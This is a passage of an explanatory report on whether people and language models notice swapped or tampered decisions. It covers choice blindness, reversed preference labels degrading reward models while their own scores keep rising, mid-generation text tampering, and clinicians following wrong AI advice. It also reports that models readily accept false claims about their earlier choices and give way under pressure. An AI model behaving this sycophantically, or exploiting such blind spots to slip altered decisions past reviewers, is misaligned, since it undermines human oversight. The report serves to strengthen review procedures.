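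Han and colleagues found the reverse when they tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions with a different kind of classifier, which could read the model's final answer more easily than the next option it would mention. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, however, the classifier's reading matched the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time. Comparing the reading with the stated answer would therefore have missed most of these errors.

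## What human and model reviewers notice

Many organisations have a person or another language model review a decision before anyone acts on it. The reviewer can read the whole record and still miss that the decision is wrong. Psychologists have studied an extreme case, in which the decision is the person's own. In *choice blindness*, someone chooses one option, receives another as though they had chosen it, and doesn't object.

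### Defending a choice they didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In 3 of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

Participants objected at once to 46 of 354 swaps (13%). The detection rate was at most 26% even when it included participants who said only afterwards that they had noticed something. Participants detected no more swaps when the two faces looked very different. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the reasons participants gave for swapped photographs as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons they gave for their real choices.

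Some of these reasons fit only the photograph in the participant's hand, such as citing dark hair after choosing a blonde woman. Others fit only the original choice, such as praising a smile when the woman in the participant's hand looked solemn. The terms for these in AI records are adapted and contradicting rationales, respectively.

The detection rate varies with the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* (2018), participants detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones, counting immediate and later reports together.

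Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. A hidden paper slip reversed the meaning of two statements and left the ratings in place. Participants then read the reversed statements aloud and explained their ratings.

| Statements | Noticed at once | Reported only afterwards | Never reported |
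|---|---|---|---|
| General moral principles | 33.8% | 10.6% | 55.6% |
| Current political and moral issues | 48.6% | 1.4% | 50.0% |

People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but even when they had given the most extreme rating possible, they missed 31.4% of reversals. More than half of participants (53%) argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

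Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that people often notice when their choice has been swapped but hesitate to report it. They swapped 8 of 30 choices between images on a computer and measured participants' pupil size, since pupils widen with surprise. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant objected, and participants later identified swaps they hadn't mentioned. Detection depended strongly on how different the images were, unlike in the original face experiment.

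A widened pupil could reflect a reaction the person isn't aware of, so the later reports are probably better evidence of whether they noticed. An unreported error gets through whether or not the reviewer noticed it, but the remedy differs. Asking directly about each record may help when reviewers notice errors and keep quiet, but it will help less when they don't notice them.

### Fifty annotators and 200 swapped preferences

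Developers train chat models partly on human preferences. Annotators read two responses and choose the better one, and a *reward model* learns from these choices to score new responses. If a fault reverses a choice, both responses stay intact and only the decision is wrong.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if their choices were swapped. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses and justified 10 of their choices. For four of those 10, the page showed the response they had rejected under a heading calling it their selection. They couldn't see the one they had chosen then.

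Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected. Language models then sorted the justifications by which response they described, with some manual checking:

| Content of the justification | Share of swaps | Nearest kind of rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that this isn't the chosen response | 9.0% | None |
| Describes the original choice | 34.5% | Contradicting |
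| Too vague to identify either response | 35.5% | Silent |
| Describes the response swapped in | 21.0% | Adapted |

One annotator chose an explanation of how Lucifer came to be associated with the planet Venus. The page then showed the response the annotator had rejected, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and the annotator praised it as "specific and accurate".

Comparing each justification with both responses could have revealed signs of a swap in up to 43.5% of cases, nearly five times as many as the annotators reported. However, Wu sorted only the justifications for swapped choices, so the false alarm rate of this comparison is unknown.

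The 9% figure is a strict count, because an annotator who criticised the displayed response without mentioning a swap counted as having missed it. Nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a later questionnaire, which fits Grassi and colleagues' explanation. Many of the choices may also have been nearly random, since the annotators agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Professional annotation tools often keep both responses on the screen, which should make a swap easier to spot.

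### What reversed labels do to a reward model

If annotators miss reversed choices, the team might hope to see the damage in the trained model. Wu trained reward models on 160,800 pairs after reversing a random share of the labels, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels. Accuracy is the share of test pairs for which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. These results are for the smaller of two models, which has 86 million parameters:

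| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Test pairs on which the model's preference changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

A fall of 0.9 points is unlikely to prompt an investigation, even though the model's preference changed on more than a tenth of the pairs. Most of the changes cancelled out, with about 6.1% of the pairs going from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would presumably occur between any two training runs, even with clean labels.

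The small fall is partly good news, since it means scattered mistakes have little effect on the model. Mistakes on close calls affect it much more. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score, the model's preference changed on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the clearest 30%. Annotators are probably also least likely to defend their choices on close calls.

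Other measurements reveal the damage. Reversing about 16% of labels halved the average difference in score between preferred and rejected responses, while a larger model with two billion parameters reached that point at about 33%. Wu's statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but they required either several trained models or a model known to be clean, and few teams have either.

The corrupted model's own scores can be misleading. Wu had reward models choose the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt. When a model was trained with half the labels reversed, the responses it chose were no better than random ones, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. But the corrupted model gave its choice a higher score when it had more responses to choose from, so a team watching that score would have seen steady improvement.

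### The UltraFeedback scoring bug

UltraFeedback is a public dataset of AI-written ratings and critiques of chatbot responses, which developers used to train models such as Zephyr. Argilla, a company that makes data annotation tools, found a fault in the dataset while preparing to train Notus, a model it released in late 2023.

Argilla's staff sorted the preferred responses by score and browsed those at the top. Some looked far too poor for their scores. The staff then displayed the written critiques beside the scores and found very negative critiques next to a 10, the maximum. They soon found hundreds of such cases and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. Argilla reported the bug to the dataset's maintainers and told the team behind Zephyr.

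The rationales in these records contradicted the scores, so a mismatch check might have found the records before anyone trained on the data. The people who found them read the rationales for responses that a model would learn to imitate, where a wrong score would do the most harm, rather than checking records at random.

Argilla stopped using the overall score and instead averaged four separate ratings, for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. After this switch, the preferred response changed in nearly half of all examples. Wu attributes this to corrected ratings, but much of the change probably came from using a different measure, so the figure overstates the effect of the bug.

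### Language models as reviewers of their own choices

Wu also tested whether language models could replace the annotators. Fifteen models compared 200 pairs of responses and explained their choices. In the next message, Wu calmly told the model that it had preferred the response it had rejected, and asked it to elaborate.

Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Wu then repeated the test with a first reply that contained only the chosen letter. Acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still objected almost every time, and one did better without the reasoning.

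The chosen letter was still in the conversation, so the models that accepted the false statement had enough information to reject it. For some models, a changed decision is much easier to notice when the record includes a written rationale than when it contains only the decision.

In another version, the message stated the model's choice correctly, then said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider. Across the thirteen models for which Wu ran this test properly, the median acceptance rate was 91.4%. Nothing was hidden, so the result measures how readily models give way. Changing one's mind about a matter of taste isn't necessarily a mistake, but a model that gives way so easily is a weak safeguard against someone who wants a decision changed. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and current leading models might respond differently.

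A more direct kind of tampering changes a model's text while the model is still writing. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, did this to 19 open-weight models with roughly 2 to 72 billion parameters. As each model answered simple factual questions, software replaced every "the" in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "canoe" or "lantern", and the model continued from the altered text. Three of the tested models then classified all the answers by majority vote.

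| Reaction | Share of answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word | 62–97% |
| Still gave the correct answer | 12–48% |
| Remarked that a word was out of place | 1–46% |
| Stated that a word had been substituted | 0–1.3% |

When models did remark on the odd word, they usually gave an innocent explanation. One ended an answer about the days of the week with "Rowboat" and then apologised for its mistake. Others blamed a typing error in the user's question.

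Cetoli also measured how improbable the words after a substitution were according to each model. This improbability rose in all 19 models, including those that hardly ever commented on the change. The rise was largest in gpt-oss-20B, yet only 13% of its answers included a remark on the odd word. A nonsense word makes the text after it harder to predict, so a rise is expected and doesn't show that the model recognised tampering. It does suggest that a model's probabilities may reveal a disturbance that its answer doesn't mention.

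Replacing "stop" with "continue" would be harder to notice than replacing "the" with "canoe", because the altered sentence would still make sense. If the decision comes last in the record, the model also has no later text to react in. However, Cetoli never asked the models to look for errors. Cetoli cites two studies that did ask, after altering models' reasoning, and both found only modest detection rates. Models also tend to answer "yes" to such questions, so a tester has to include unaltered text to measure the false alarm rate.

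### Judging someone else's decision

Choice blindness experiments don't measure how often ordinary reviewers would notice a changed decision. Participants had made the choice themselves, so they could have remembered it, but they may also have wanted to appear consistent. They had no reason to suspect a trick, and nobody had asked them to look for mistakes. A supervisor reading the pump record has no earlier choice to remember, but can see the pressure and the limit on the page and is expected to check them. Reviewers, like the participants, can probably find reasons easily for whatever decision is in front of them.

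Reviewers of an AI record often find reasons for the decision already written there. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) measured how such reasons affect judgment. They used 100 multiple-choice questions from two tests, one about social situations and one about general common sense. People rated the correct answer and one wrong answer to each question from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some also read arguments written by GPT-4o for the answer, against it, or both.

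This table gives the difference between the average ratings of correct and wrong answers, calculated from the published figures. A larger difference means people distinguished between them more clearly.

| Arguments shown with each answer | Social situations | General common sense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.76 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.97 | 1.46 |

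An argument in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point and lowered those of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious may make people doubt it. Showing both arguments didn't restore the original gap between correct and wrong answers. These people could answer the questions well without help, but reading a persuasive case made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. An adapted rationale could have the same effect on a reviewer, which would be a reason to look at the evidence first. The ratings are averages, though, so they don't show how often an argument would change a reviewer's final decision.

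### Professionals given wrong AI advice

Experiments in medicine come closer to real review, because the participants know the subject and have the case in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

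| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly, right suggestion | Graded correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Of the later suggestions, 30% were wrong, so they had far more chances to become suspicious than they would with a product that rarely fails.

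Some people who agree with a wrong suggestion would have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) measured this by generating suggestions in every consultation but hiding them in some. Physicians' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when it was visible and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish how many errors the display caused, but it does show that counting every match as blind trust in the AI would greatly exaggerate the problem.

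Reviewers who distrust a recommendation don't always reject it. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a group made up mostly of nurses trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgment, perhaps because they were specialists looking at images from their own field.

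Experience may not solve the problem either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classified as very or barely sensitive to a drug. Both groups responded equally well to the treatment, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the results.

The evidence that explanations help is weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with a prediction and highlighting on the image. The last increase wasn't statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses. AI suggestions strongly influenced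 the doses, but adding a simple explanation didn't increase that influence. The doctors' opinions of how useful the explanations were also didn't match the effect on their prescriptions.

Neither result is specific to wrong suggestions, the kind that matters here. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce excessive reliance on AI and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

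The explanations in the neurosurgery and intensive care studies also differed from the pump's rationale, which contradicted the decision. They highlighted part of an image or listed the most important factors, and a reader can't easily tell when such an explanation supports a different decision. Readers are much more likely to notice the conflict in a sentence such as "pressure exceeds the limit", so these studies may understate how useful written reasons are when they contradict the decision.

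Reviewers can also reject good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), doctors looking for signs of disease in the oesophagus disregarded a correct AI suggestion and gave a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Training reviewers to be more suspicious could therefore prevent some errors but cause others.

### Comparing review procedures

Organisations can change how people review records without changing the AI system. The evidence for four such procedures is uneven, and part of the case for each is inference:

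| Procedure | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Decide before seeing the system's decision | Readers who did this still changed some answers for the worse after wrong AI feedback | Saving the first decision exposes conflicts that the reviewer later gives up |
| State which decision the rationale implies | People can usually infer a verdict from written reasons | Doing this during routine review catches more errors |
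| Add records with known errors | Planted swaps measure how often people object | Reviewers do equally well on real errors |
| Require an answer about every decision | People often notice a swap without mentioning it | A direct question makes them mention it |

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* (2025) had readers interpret X-ray examinations before and after seeing an AI decision and a highlighted image. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 4.8 points, and students' accuracy fell by 9.6. These losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, but the tasks and readers were different. The figures come only from people who had decided before seeing the AI's answer, so they don't show how much deciding first helped.

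The procedure becomes more useful if software saves the first decision. Suppose the pump supervisor sees only the pressure and the limit, and enters "stop". The system then reveals "continue operation", with the adapted rationale about a start-up peak. Even if this persuades the supervisor, the software can still report that the two decisions differed.

This takes more work because the reviewer has to judge every case from scratch. The reviewer's mistakes also cause false alarms. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists gave the wrong grade about a fifth of the time even when shown a correct suggestion. Checking grades against the judgments of readers like these would flag at least one correct grade in five, and if real errors were rare, they would be hard to find among the false alarms.

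**Stating the implied decision.** In the PRIMEAPE tests, people could usually infer a hidden verdict from the rationale, which is direct evidence for part of this procedure. They had no other task, so a busy reviewer might do worse.

The decision probably has to be hidden from the reviewer. In the moral attitudes experiment, the researchers repeated each reversed position back to the participant as a question beginning "so you do agree that", and participants still accepted half or more of the reversals. Having a supervisor confirm "so the pump continues?" could fail in the same way, because the question repeats the decision instead of asking what the reasons support. Even with the decision hidden, the procedure has the same difficulty with silent and adapted rationales as an automated mismatch check.

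A manager could reverse the decision in some past records with known correct answers, mix them into the reviewer's normal work, and count how many the reviewer catches. Wu's annotator experiment used essentially this design, and the annotators caught 18 of 200 planted errors.

A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's true detection rate. If the reviewer catches 10 of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. If the reviewer catches 100 of 200, it narrows to about 43% to 57%. The manager also needs to count how often the reviewer rejects sound records.

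Johansson and colleagues found that participants became suspicious after detecting a swap. When they excluded everything after each person's first detection, the detection rate was significantly lower. A reviewer who discovers a planted error may likewise become more alert for a while, which is useful in practice but makes the measured rate higher than it would be during ordinary reviewing.

The planted errors should include rationales that contradict the altered decision, don't address it, or have been rewritten to support it, with a separate detection rate for each. Otherwise a reviewer could score well by catching obvious contradictions and still miss every error with a convincing rationale. Software also has to keep the altered records away from anything that acts on them, or the test could restart an unsafe pump.

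Grassi and colleagues' results suggest that a review form shouldn't treat silence as approval. The form could require reviewers to say whether the evidence supports the decision on every record, with "not sure" as an option. This would give hesitant reviewers an easy way to report a doubt, but on a long shift they might start choosing "yes" automatically. Their answers on records with planted errors would show whether that was happening.
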